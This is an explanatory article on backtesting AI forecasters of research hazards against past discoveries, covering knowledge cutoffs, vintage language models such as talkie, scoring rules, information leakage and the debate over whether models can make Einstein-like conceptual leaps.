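# Testing AI forecasts of research hazards on past discoveries

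## What it means to test a hazard forecaster on past discoveries

Some lines of research lead to results that can do great harm. A hazard forecaster estimates how likely a line of research is to yield something catastrophic, and how that could happen. A funder or regulator could consult one before the work begins. Today the forecaster is usually a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to write and answer questions in ordinary language. One way to find out whether its forecasts deserve trust is to give it only what scientists had published by some earlier date, ask for a forecast, and compare the forecast with what happened.

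A warning is most useful before anyone has done the research, but its accuracy shows only afterwards, sometimes very long afterwards. Testing a forecaster on past discoveries avoids that wait. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a review of fourteen hazards, dated the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. It also projected that many thousands of Europeans would die over the following fifty years from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos dust causes, so the full toll is still unknown. Governments often act late for a similar reason. *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, by Andrews, observes that legislators and administrators often want evidence of harm before they will act.

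A backtest avoids the wait by giving a forecaster only the information available at a past date, the test date, and scoring its forecasts against what then happened. Each such forecast is a retrodiction, meaning that the testers already know the outcome but the forecaster should not. (Historians use the word differently. In *Predicting The Past* (2026), it means an inference about undocumented history, where nobody already has the answer.) A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training text is supposed to end, and in a clean backtest it is no later than the test date.

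The alternative is a live test, in which people record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome and score them later. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this the gold standard and note that it can take months or years. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks evidence for claims about machine discovery in a similar way, with rediscovery of known results at the bottom, tests limited to what was known at a past date in the middle, and predictions on unsolved problems at the top. A live test for hazards could take decades, which is the main reason to accept the weaker evidence of a backtest.

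### Where backtesting comes from

The practice is familiar from finance, where a trader can test a new rule for buying and selling on old prices before risking money on it. Bank supervisors adopted a related check in the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* (1996), since superseded, under which banks compared their actual trading results with the risk measures from their own models. Financial records can also change after the fact. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002; many databases no longer carry the figures that investors saw at the time, so a backtest on those databases uses numbers that were not available then.

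The scoring method comes from weather forecasting. Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to grade forecasts when Brier (1950), at the US Weather Bureau, took up the problem in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The standard score for probability forecasts is now called the Brier score.

Researchers who study language models as forecasters adopted both. The closest published protocol for science is in Mao's *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026). Mao fixes a cutoff date, has a system generate research questions from the earlier literature, and freezes them. Mao then defines a window of later years, retrieves the papers from it that bear on each question, and judges whether they answered it. A hazard test would need the same discipline, but the system would forecast hazards instead of generating research questions.

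### One test, step by step

X-rays are a convenient example because they caused real harm quickly. Wilhelm Röntgen announced them in the last days of 1895, and the first reports of radiation injuries appeared in 1896.

If testers pick only famous disasters, a forecaster that rates every line of research as dangerous will score perfectly. They therefore also need negative controls, which are lines of research from the same period that proved harmless.

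The testers must next choose a test date, which determines what the forecaster has to predict. In January 1896, it would have Röntgen's announcement of X-rays but no reports of injuries, if the testers have correctly traced the earliest one. By January 1897, it could repeat what medical journals had already reported. If the date were 1890, it would have to predict the discovery of X-rays as well as the burns they cause.

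The testers then assemble only the literature that a well-read person could have had by the test date. In a pilot on astronomy, Mao kept 2,512 papers dated up to the end of 2020 in one collection and 1,891 later papers in another, and a script rejected any question that relied on evidence from after the cutoff. The job is harder for a test date of 1896, because many old texts survive in reprints with later introductions and footnotes.

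The test also needs a forecaster whose knowledge ends at the same cutoff date as the literature. The easy way is to tell a modern model to ignore anything it learned from after that date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) gives a prompt of this kind, which tells the model to use only facts that were public before the cutoff, date each one, and omit any that it is unsure predate the cutoff. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that such instructions do not stop models from recalling economic data. More fundamentally, they argue that if a model's training text contains the outcome, a correct forecast doesn't show whether the model predicted the outcome or remembered it.

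The expensive way is to train a "vintage" model from scratch only on text from before a chosen date, as Owain Evans proposed in *Vintage Large Language Models*. The date has to suit the discovery being tested. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model whose training text is meant to end in 1930. That model would be no use for testing forecasts about X-rays, because its sources cover more than thirty years of experience with radiation injuries.

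The wording of a question can give the answer away. "Will the new rays burn the skin?" reveals the mechanism. A more open question, such as "What serious harm could come of this work by 1906, and how likely is it?", avoids this but leaves more for a judge to decide later, and the testers still have to write down beforehand what counts as serious. Names can also give the answer away. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model saw two rival accounts of the same evidence and had to pick the one that reinterpreted it, as Einstein's relativity did with Lorentz's aether theory. Across three historical episodes and two invented ones, the model chose correctly 87% of the time with the names left in and 48% with the names replaced, where guessing gives 50%. The experiment tested theories rather than hazards, but a hazard question that names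 X-rays would invite the same recognition.

The forecaster then gives a probability and a mechanism. For X-rays, a good answer might be a 0.4 probability of serious injury, based on the burns that physicians had already seen strong electric light cause. The testers freeze the answer before comparing it with anything that came later. Mao treats freezing as the rule the whole protocol depends on, because people who can still edit an answer gradually bring it closer to what they have since learned about later events.

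### Scoring the answer

For the probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave in case $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster considered four lines of research, one of which proved dangerous. It gave the dangerous one a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, and their average is 0.075, which is the score. A forecaster that answered 0.25 every time would have scored 0.1875, and one that answered 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25.

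Catastrophes are rare, though, and the Brier score is a poor measure of skill for rare events. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always states the true base rate $b$ can expect a score of $b(1-b)$. For events that happen 5% of the time, this is 0.0475, so even a perfect forecaster, who would score 0, could do only slightly better.

The problem gets worse when catastrophes are rarer. Suppose one of a hundred lines of research leads to catastrophe. A forecaster that always answers zero gets a Brier score of 0.01, where lower is better. A forecaster that gives the dangerous line 0.9 and each harmless one 0.15 scores about 0.022, more than twice as bad, although it was the only one to give any warning. The logarithmic score, which averages the logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened, gives the forecaster that always answers zero the worst possible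 score, because it ruled out something that happened. But a forecaster that always answers 1% still scores better than the one that gave the warning (−0.056 against −0.162, where higher is better).

Both measures work as designed, but they don't account for the fact that a missed catastrophe does far more harm than a false alarm. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration (whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time). A hazard backtest should probably also list the probabilities the forecaster gave to the real dangers next to those it gave to the harmless controls.

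A human or machine judge needs to grade the predicted mechanism, because a forecaster that put 0.7 on serious harm from X-rays only because it expected them to ignite lamp gas would not have foreseen the actual harm. Judges might not agree well on harder cases. Two human annotators in Mao's study, working independently, agreed at only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Leading language models agreed with one another at 0.60, so agreement among models would have made the labels look much more reliable than they were. The judges in that study were grading what became of research questions, and grading an account of how harm comes about looks no easier.

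### Discovery, danger and realised harm

"How dangerous is this research?" can hide three separate questions. Will researchers make the discovery? Would it be dangerous if they did? Would the danger then turn into actual harm? The probability of harm by this route is a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{discovery}) \times P(\text{danger} \mid \text{discovery}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{discovery, danger})$$

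Multiplying 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gives 0.02. That number could also describe a discovery that almost nobody expects but that would certainly cause a disaster. A funder would want to treat the two cases differently, but a single number for "risk" does not distinguish them.

A hazard forecaster must forecast the danger of a discovery. If it is assessing an open-ended research programme rather than a stated discovery, it must also forecast what the programme will discover, because the programme's hazard is the chance that it finds something dangerous. In the X-ray example, a forecaster tested as of January 1896 has to forecast only the danger of X-rays, but one tested as of 1890 has to forecast their discovery as well.

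A hazard forecaster need not forecast realised harm, which depends on what people go on to do. A warning that people heed can prevent the harm it describes, and it would then count as wrong under a score based on casualties. Recombinant DNA raises this difficulty, because scientists took precautions and the feared harm did not come. Warnings also fail for reasons largely unrelated to their quality. In its preface to the 2001 review, the European Environment Agency judged that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information.

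A drawback of scoring danger instead of casualties is that the testers must decide what a discovery made possible, including harms that never occurred, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree. For fission weapons, physics settles most of these questions. For other cases, the testers will need to set a written standard before they see any forecasts.

### What researchers have run so far

As of early December 2026, nobody has published results of the full test on hazards. Existing experiments cover parts of it, and most concern discovery.

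The largest test is from Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026). *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* used 17,429 questions built from 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. It separately scored predictions of whether an advance would happen, by what mechanism, and when. On advances from after its knowledge cutoff, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the right mechanism from four options 79% of the time. It was right about whether an advance would happen 49% of the time, while always answering no would have been right 57% of the time. Its predicted dates were nine and a half months too late on average. Newer models may do better. No one has checked whether the pattern carries over to hazards. If it does, a forecaster could describe convincingly how a discovery might do harm while its probabilities were nearly useless.

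*BackTrend* (2026) tests whether systems can identify early, faint signs of scientific topics that later matured. Every system scored low, even though some of the models may have learned in training how the topics turned out. Similarly, in Mao's study, a language model wrote questions about the right subjects but did not anticipate particular findings. Later papers addressed 96% of the questions the model wrote unaided, against 73% of questions from random templates, but they answered the model's questions no more often than the random ones.

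Vintage models have so far served other purposes. Levine and colleagues used theirs to measure how surprising later events were, and *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) cites a recent attempt at a test, suggested by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, of whether a model trained on text without general relativity can find similar principles. The nearest thing to a question about catastrophe came in an informal chat, reproduced in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, in which talkie called a second world war unlikely. A single answer with no probability attached cannot be scored.

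Live tests, in which the model and its forecasts are frozen before the target papers appear, have barely begun. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports a backtest and describes a live test, the stronger version, as future work. Mao has frozen 200 research questions, dated 17 August 2026, for scoring against the literature of 2027 to 2030.

The main precedent for hazards is a European Environment Agency review by human specialists, who went back through the record of each hazard, dated the early warnings and traced how people responded. They dated the signal for action on CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer, to 1974, but acknowledged that important earlier clues may have gone unnoticed. The specialists knew the outcomes and gave no probabilities. All fourteen of their cases were already well-known hazards, so the review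 can't be used to count false alarms.

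## Four views on what such a test can show

Nobody has yet run the full test on hazards, so people argue about its value mostly from principle, and they hold four main positions. Most of them wrote about scientific discovery or forecasting in general, so applying their arguments to hazards means extending them.

### History as the source of right answers

The argument for backtesting starts from a shortage of good examples. A language model learns to imitate text, which does not by itself teach it to say true things or propose sound scientific ideas. Training a model to do so, and grading it, requires examples of good answers. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans calls these examples gold standards and names three main sources. People can rate a model's answers, but only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. An algorithm can grade answers where fixed rules decide which answers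 are right, as in a board game. Where neither method works, the examples can come from the historical record.

Human ratings and algorithms are nearly useless for grading forecasts of research hazards. Experts grading a warning about a new line of research would be guessing at the same unknown outcome as the forecaster, and no algorithm computes whether a research programme will cause harm. Evans does not discuss research hazards, but his argument is probably stronger for them than for the uses he does discuss.

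One of his examples comes close. Evans would test whether a model trained only on text up to 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic, could predict a pandemic, and whether it could predict what would happen next as evidence accumulated during the first year, when human forecasters were often wrong. Testers could use this design for hazards by moving the test date forward in steps. A forecaster that first gave X-rays a high probability of harm in February 1896 would be more useful than one that first did so in November, even though both would have been right.

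In May 2026 five researchers turned the general idea into a protocol that they call the Einstein Test. They want to know whether an AI system can make a transformative breakthrough, such as relativity or evolution, on its own. The protocol has four stages:

1. The system's developers submit its architecture, specification and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles a dataset of everything known before it, leaving out all later knowledge. The system may train on this dataset and return to it during the test. The testers check that it learned from nothing else.
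3. The testing team points the system to the unsolved problems that scientists of the time faced.
4. Human experts act as the system's research assistant. If it asks for the result of an experiment, they supply the data, provided that people of the period had the data or could have obtained them. If the experiment was not feasible then, they say so. The system can then design another approach, and the experts have to see that someone carries it out.

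The run ends when the system reports that it has finished, keeps giving a wrong answer or gives up. To pass, it must produce a solution that is formally equivalent to the historical one or better. The five proposers don't specify how many breakthroughs a system would have to reproduce, and they acknowledge that keeping later knowledge out of the dataset would be a significant challenge. They think success on past breakthroughs could indicate success on new ones.

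In the third stage, guidance can give away the answer. The proposers themselves warn against this "guiding hand". Yet one problem they suggest for a system that knows only pre-1905 physics is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, which is a result of special relativity.

A hazard test would need to change the protocol. A theory can pass or fail, but testers can only judge a forecast that gives a disaster a probability of 0.3 by scoring it alongside many others. The research assistant creates another problem, because the data it supplies could give away the answer. If a forecaster had asked in January 1896 what an hour under an X-ray tube does to skin, it would have asked the right question, and the reply would almost have settled the matter. Testers would therefore need to record the forecaster's probability before supplying any data. They should probably also give credit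 for the request, because a funder who received it could run the experiment.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave the idea its best-known form in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count success as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. (The press also calls this challenge the Einstein Test.)

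Early attempts at this kind of rediscovery have had little success. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that an independent researcher trained only on material from before 1900. The researcher prompted it with a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One output suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But the model mostly failed, and it tended to imitate the phrasing of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena. One independent project is weak evidence about what a large laboratory could do with the same cutoff.

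### The case for live tests

Paleka and colleagues call live tests the "gold standard", whereas Evans uses the term for a source of correct answers. These views are compatible, because a live test also takes its answers from history but has to wait for the events to happen. The dispute is over whether testers can use existing answers without revealing them to the AI.

Paleka and colleagues give two reasons for doubt. The first is that a good score may reflect leaked knowledge, which can reach a forecaster through training, a search engine or the question itself. They illustrate the last route with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. Hazard questions allow a similar inference. Few people ask about the dangers of forgotten research programmes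 from the 1890s, so a question about a programme from that decade is some evidence that it was dangerous.

Their second reason, which would apply even if nothing leaked, is that a model that scores well on a benchmark may not forecast well elsewhere. Many benchmark questions come from websites where people post their own predictions, and a model that has read those predictions can copy them. Similarly, a forecaster in a hazard backtest could repeat a warning that a scientist had already published. That would be useful, since people often overlook published warnings, but it takes less skill than seeing a danger that nobody had written down.

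Benchmarks can also reward gambling. Suppose forecasters in September 2024 had to answer many questions about American politics in 2025. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners of the coming presidential election. One that assumed a particular winner would do very badly half the time and very well the other half. Testers who compare many forecasters and keep the best will tend to keep one that gambled and won. A hazard test has the same weakness if its dangerous cases resemble one another. A forecaster that always assumed anything involving radiation was deadly would score very well on X-rays and fission, and testers could not detect this prejudice from the score alone.

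Paleka and colleagues think a finished system or a research claim should be tested live, which leaves backtests a role in development. They suggest improving backtests by using only questions for which testers could by now have confirmed any of the possible answers, and by testing over several separate periods. They acknowledge that they have no proof that the flaws they found inflated any published results, and they think some of the flaws may not change how forecasters rank.

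The long wait of a live test is also a problem for hazards because a forecaster frozen today would be out of use by the time it could be scored on a slow-acting chemical. Testers could shorten the wait by asking about early signs, such as whether anyone will report an injury within two years, but this would not test how well the forecaster predicts catastrophe.

### A short and selected record

No one seems to have argued at length that history provides too little evidence to certify a hazard forecaster, but the parts of the argument can be found in work on other subjects.

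Research has caused few catastrophes, and historians have documented only some of them well. A forecaster that misses one danger in five could still get a perfect score on four cases. The cases are also a biased sample. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this problem, known as survivorship bias, with a company that closes early in 2025. Newspapers stop writing about it, so people who generate questions from news reports will rarely ask about its revenue later that year, although that was a good question in 2024.

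Similarly, if scientists abandon a research programme because it worries them, it leaves few papers and no disaster, so it won't appear on a list compiled from disasters. A programme whose harm nobody has traced may even enter the test as a negative control. A forecaster that correctly called it dangerous would then lose marks for a false alarm.

The amount of text that survives on a subject could be a clue to how important it became, even if every page carries the right date. Evans, who favours backtesting, concedes in *Vintage Large Language Models* that there is "a shadow of the future on past data", because what people store depends on what they care about. After 1945, historians had good reason to collect and translate the nuclear physics of the 1930s, but much less reason to do the same for a subject from that period that came to nothing.

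A backtest cannot include a line of research that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to run the test. The outcomes that a regulator most wants to avoid may therefore differ from the available cases in kind as well as in size.

These objections are good reasons to doubt that passing the test would show a forecaster to be reliable, but weaker reasons to ignore a failure. If a forecaster given the physics of early 1939 found no prospect of a weapon, a funder would have learned something important about that forecaster at little cost. The objections also apply to human advisers, who learned from the same few cases and seldom have a scored record.

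### Science that needs a leap

The most fundamental objection is that the earlier literature does not contain the decisive ideas in unprecedented science, so a system that has only read that literature could not reach them. Zahavy (2026) makes this argument about discovery in *LLMs can't jump*, starting from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter. In the diagram, a scientist jumps from experience to axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory, and then reasons from them to consequences that can be checked against experience.

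To identify what the jump involves, Zahavy uses a division of reasoning into three kinds that he takes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. With X-ray burns as the example, they look like this:

- **Deduction** goes from a rule and a case to a result. X-rays burn skin and this hand spent an hour under the tube, so it will burn.
- **Induction** goes from many cases and their results to a rule. Hand after hand burned following exposure, so X-rays burn skin.
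- **Abduction** goes from a surprising result to a case, or a new rule, that would explain it. A technician's hand has burned although nothing hot came near it, so perhaps the invisible rays did it.

Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He argues that general relativity needed abduction, because induction had almost nothing to work on. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that inertial mass (how hard a body is to accelerate) equals gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls on it). The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A model learns by reducing the error in its predictions. With Newton's theory the error was already close to zero, so reducing it would not have led the model to a new account of space and time.

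Deduction could not have supplied the new axioms either, since it needs axioms to start from. Zahavy credits them to an imagined physical experience. Einstein pictured a person in free fall who feels no weight, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which is now called the equivalence principle. Language models have no bodily experience to base such a thought experiment on. Zahavy therefore expects progress from "world models", systems that simulate a physical environment in which an AI can act.

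He concedes that an AI that searched the literature for contradictions could plausibly have noticed that Maxwell's constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. He also thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions of 1915.

Einstein had the idea of the equivalence principle in 1907 and published an early version within months, so a model trained on text up to 1911, Hassabis's cutoff, could have learned it from that text. The challenge would still be hard, because Einstein settled some of his other assumptions only in 1912 and 1913. But the training text would already include the leap that matters most to Zahavy, so a cutoff of 1906 would test his claim better.

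### Replies to Zahavy

Several writers have attacked the idea that abduction needs a body. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, offers one documented counterexample. Given a figure about the lasting displacement that a gravitational wave leaves behind, a model proposed that the central mathematical structure was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map matter from the distorted images of galaxies. It then verified the match. Farmer argues only that, if this was a genuine abduction, it is enough to refute the claim that abduction without a body is impossible. Defenders of Zahavy can still dispute whether it was one.

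Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, relay an objection by another critic, Zheng-Xin, that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction. But Feynman's route starts from quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1911, so it doesn't help a model with Hassabis's cutoff.

Balani and Panda's example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in discrete amounts. He did not need to imagine a fall to do this. They still conclude that language models cannot make such leaps, but their reason is that keeping a wrong theory has no physical consequences for a model. Their history is open to question. They say Planck was responding to a contradiction within classical theory and had no dataset to compress, but *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* lists his early radiation formula among equations that fitted the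 data before anyone could explain them.

In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) came closer to testing the leap itself. They gave fourteen models small mathematical structures with a part missing. Each puzzle has an obvious way to fill the gap, but the stated constraints rule it out and leave one correct answer, apart from the choice of names. The models returned the obvious answer only once in 13,300 constrained attempts. On the main set of puzzles, three models gave the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials combined. So models can drop a natural assumption when someone tells them what the answer must satisfy. The experiment did not test whether they can work out those requirements for themselves, as Einstein had to.

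The other reply is based on what AI achieved in 2026. In May an AI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős thought that a regular grid was essentially the best way to arrange points so that as many pairs as possible are the same distance apart (Hulick, *How AI solved an open math problem*). The model found a more complicated arrangement in which the number of such pairs grows faster. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom 张 quotes, called the result a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force, but he added that it still combined ideas from the existing literature. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, likewise wrote in May that the systems were mostly reusing published techniques, although he also called their progress astoundingly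 fast.

Such results make "structurally incapable" hard to defend as a claim about all of science. They don't refute Zahavy directly, because he limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says that mathematics would need a different kind of simulation. Mullainathan's own work gives Zahavy some support. According to 张, Mullainathan and his colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different incorrect law of gravity for each system.

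The Erdős result matters for hazards, though, regardless of who is right about Einstein. A forecaster that can combine published ideas in ways no human had tried could find dangers that every specialist overlooked, if the relevant ideas had already been published.

### Does foreseeing a danger take the same leap?

Forecasting a discovery's hazards often does not require a new theory. Suppose the discovery is already public, as X-rays were in January 1896. A forecaster would know that the new rays pass through flesh and darken photographic plates, and that strong electric light can burn skin. It could connect these facts and suspect that the rays might burn skin too, without a new theory of matter. Zahavy's paper accepts that language models can deduce conclusions from given premises. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he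 also accepts that they can do ordinary abduction, which means picking the likeliest explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. A forecaster with those two skills could have issued a useful warning about X-rays.

Other dangers work through mechanisms that nobody has thought of yet. Hermann Muller did not show that X-rays cause mutations until 1927, and a forecaster in 1896 could hardly have described that damage. It could still have given a sizeable probability to some unknown kind of serious harm, because powerful new agents have often injured the people who handle them. It would then do well on probability but badly on mechanism. A funder could act on such a forecast by paying for animal tests and limiting exposure, but would not know which precautions mattered most.

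Zahavy's objection is strongest when the forecaster must also anticipate the discovery, as in the 1890 version of the X-ray test. Even then, predicting that someone will discover something is easier than discovering it. A forecaster might expect physicists who experiment with electrical discharges to find something new and powerful without knowing what. But it would need good judgement about which programmes will succeed, and Wu and colleagues found current models weak at predicting whether an advance will happen.

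*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* argues that AI in physics has become very good at prediction but still can't pose the right questions. This is a milder version of the objection, but it may be more troublesome in practice. In a backtest, the testers ask what could go wrong with a line of research, so the forecaster doesn't have to come up with the question. A regulator can do the same by putting a standard question to every proposal. The weakness would show when the standard question is too vague to be useful and the forecaster has to think of a specific one.

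### Where the views part

The disagreements are about four questions. One is whether testers can keep information about later events out of a model, and out of the wording of their questions, well enough for a good score to be meaningful. Evans thinks testers can get such leakage low enough for the exercise to be interesting, while Paleka and colleagues think testers usually underestimate it.

Another question is what anyone could have foreseen in each historical case. Without an answer, testers can't tell whether a forecaster missed a foreseeable danger or had no chance of predicting it, and they can't judge how often a warning would have needed the kind of leap that Zahavy describes.

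People who distrust the historical record question how much a few cases can prove, given how the cases were chosen and how much they have in common.

The last question is whether a forecaster that succeeds on past discoveries would also succeed on science without precedent. The proposers of the Einstein Test expect some of that success to carry over. Zahavy's argument gives a reason to expect little of it to carry over when the danger depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

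## Building a model that stops at a chosen date

The strictest way to limit a forecaster to information from before a chosen date is to train a vintage model from scratch, but this is expensive, and testers would have to repeat it for each new date. Researchers have therefore also tried cheaper methods, in which they start with a modern model and try to suppress what it learned about later events.

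### Asking a modern model to forget

The easiest method is to prompt a modern model to answer as if its knowledge ended in, say, 1939. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such prompts on three sets of questions. The factual questions were about things that later changed, such as who is president. The vocabulary questions were about the meanings of words. With a 2010 cutoff, for example, a model should define "TikTok" as the sound of a clock. The hardest questions required the model to ignore the consequences of later events. With a 2018 cutoff, it should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 had not yet happened.

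Prompts got three leading models of the time to answer without using later knowledge on about 82.5% of the factual questions and 70% of the vocabulary questions, but on only 19.2% of the questions about consequences. They worked fairly well when a question named the later knowledge to be excluded, and badly when a later event influenced the answer without being named. Most hazard questions are of the second kind, like the one about the Olympics. A question about what could come of uranium research in 1939 doesn't mention Hiroshima, but knowledge of Hiroshima will influence a modern model's answer.

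Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time.

Better prompts also help. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate their cutoff in one sentence and then recall relevant facts with their dates. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions about consequences from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered it to 25.1%, perhaps because reasoning aloud brought up later facts. That is hard to reconcile with the good results of DeepSeek-R1 and o3, which also reason before they answer.

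Asai and colleagues also tested another model, Llama 3.3, on 900 historical events. They told it to pretend that its knowledge stopped at a date up to nine years before each event, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. The right answer was always "no", and with the best prompt the model gave it 89.5% of the time. However, a prompt that only made the model more likely to say "no" would also have scored well.

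Newer models may follow these instructions better, but a prompt changes only how a model answers, not what it has learned. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, compare such a model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot forget the war that followed. They conclude that no prompt can fully remove hindsight. A model imitating ignorance could also overcorrect, and give a danger a low probability because its training data showed that the danger was real. Testers could not tell whether the low number came from a lack of warnings in the old literature or from this overcorrection.

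### Dating the documents

If a forecaster uses a search tool during the test, testers can also limit the tool to documents dated before the test date, much as Mao separated earlier astronomy papers from later ones. This limit doesn't remove later information that a modern model already learned in training.

It could be more useful as a supplement to a clean model. A model with a cutoff of 1930 could read papers from 1931 to 1938 and then make a forecast as of 1939. But vintage models can't yet read much at once. TypewriterLM, one of the larger ones, can take in 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words). That is roughly 6,000 words, or one or two journal articles.

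Another approach is to attach a date to every document in the training text, so that a single model can learn how the right answer depends on the year. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) reviews several versions. Dhingra and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in hidden words using each document's date as well as the words around the gap. Rosin and Radinsky (2022) built the dates into attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a model gives each surrounding word.

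A single model trained on text tagged by date could serve every test date, and it could learn language and reasoning from modern text as well as old. But it would also learn about events after the test date. Using a "1939" tag would only make the model imitate that year, and the imitation may fail in the same cases where prompting a model to imitate 1939 fails.

### talkie, a model from 1930

Only training a model from scratch keeps later knowledge out from the start. The best-documented large example is talkie, which Levine and colleagues released in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The cutoff follows from US copyright law, under which works published through 1930 are now in the public domain. For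 this reason, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, hoped the team would also release the training text.

To find out how much training on old text weakens talkie, Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" with the same design and trained it on web pages, using the same amount of computation. On standard tests, talkie did worse on average, but leaving out questions about things nobody could have known in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were about equally good at basic language understanding and at working with numbers.

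Part of the remaining gap probably comes from bad text recognition. Publications from 1930 were printed on paper, so software has to transcribe every page from a scan, and it makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments using the same amount of computation, a model trained on conventional software's transcriptions of old texts reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. Newer recognition software based on language models is more accurate, but the team found that it tends to insert modern facts into old documents. They are building their own system to avoid this.

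Errors in recognizing scanned text may be an even bigger problem for a hazard forecaster. Conventional software can handle only simple layouts and clean scans, and scientific papers are full of equations and tables. A model could end up understanding the novels of the 1920s well but the physics poorly.

A cutoff of 1930 also doesn't make a model think like someone in 1930. *Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests of how well models represent the past, found talkie only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade. The paper points out that talkie's training text covers a century, and that training on old text doesn't guarantee that a model will understand the differences within it. A forecaster with this weakness might treat the chemistry of 1880 as current in 1930. Training a vintage model with date tags would help, because it could then learn which ideas were new.

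### Measuring surprise

The closest that Levine and colleagues came to testing foresight was to measure how surprising later history was to talkie. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature, "On This Day", and calculated how improbable the model found each one. The measure is bits per byte:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length of the description in bytes}}$$

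Here $P(\text{description})$ is the probability that the model assigns to that exact sequence of words, and a byte is about one letter of English. A 100-letter description scores 1 if its probability is $2^{-100}$ and 1.5 if its probability is $2^{-150}$. Dividing by length makes short and long descriptions comparable.

Surprise rose after the cutoff, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. Surprise rose around each vintage model's own cutoff, while a modern model, Llama 3.1, showed no such rise. The effect therefore seems to come from where the training text stops.

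Surprise is a crude measure of foresight. A description can be surprising because nobody expected the event or because it contains a name that did not exist in 1930, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. The plateau could mean that the world of 1970 was no harder to foresee than that of 1960, or only that the vocabulary was by then about as unfamiliar as it could get. To use surprise for hazards, testers could compare pairs of sentences that differ only in the outcome, such as "the new rays injured many of those who worked with them" and "the new rays injured none of those who worked with them". The difference between the two scores would depend much less on vocabulary.

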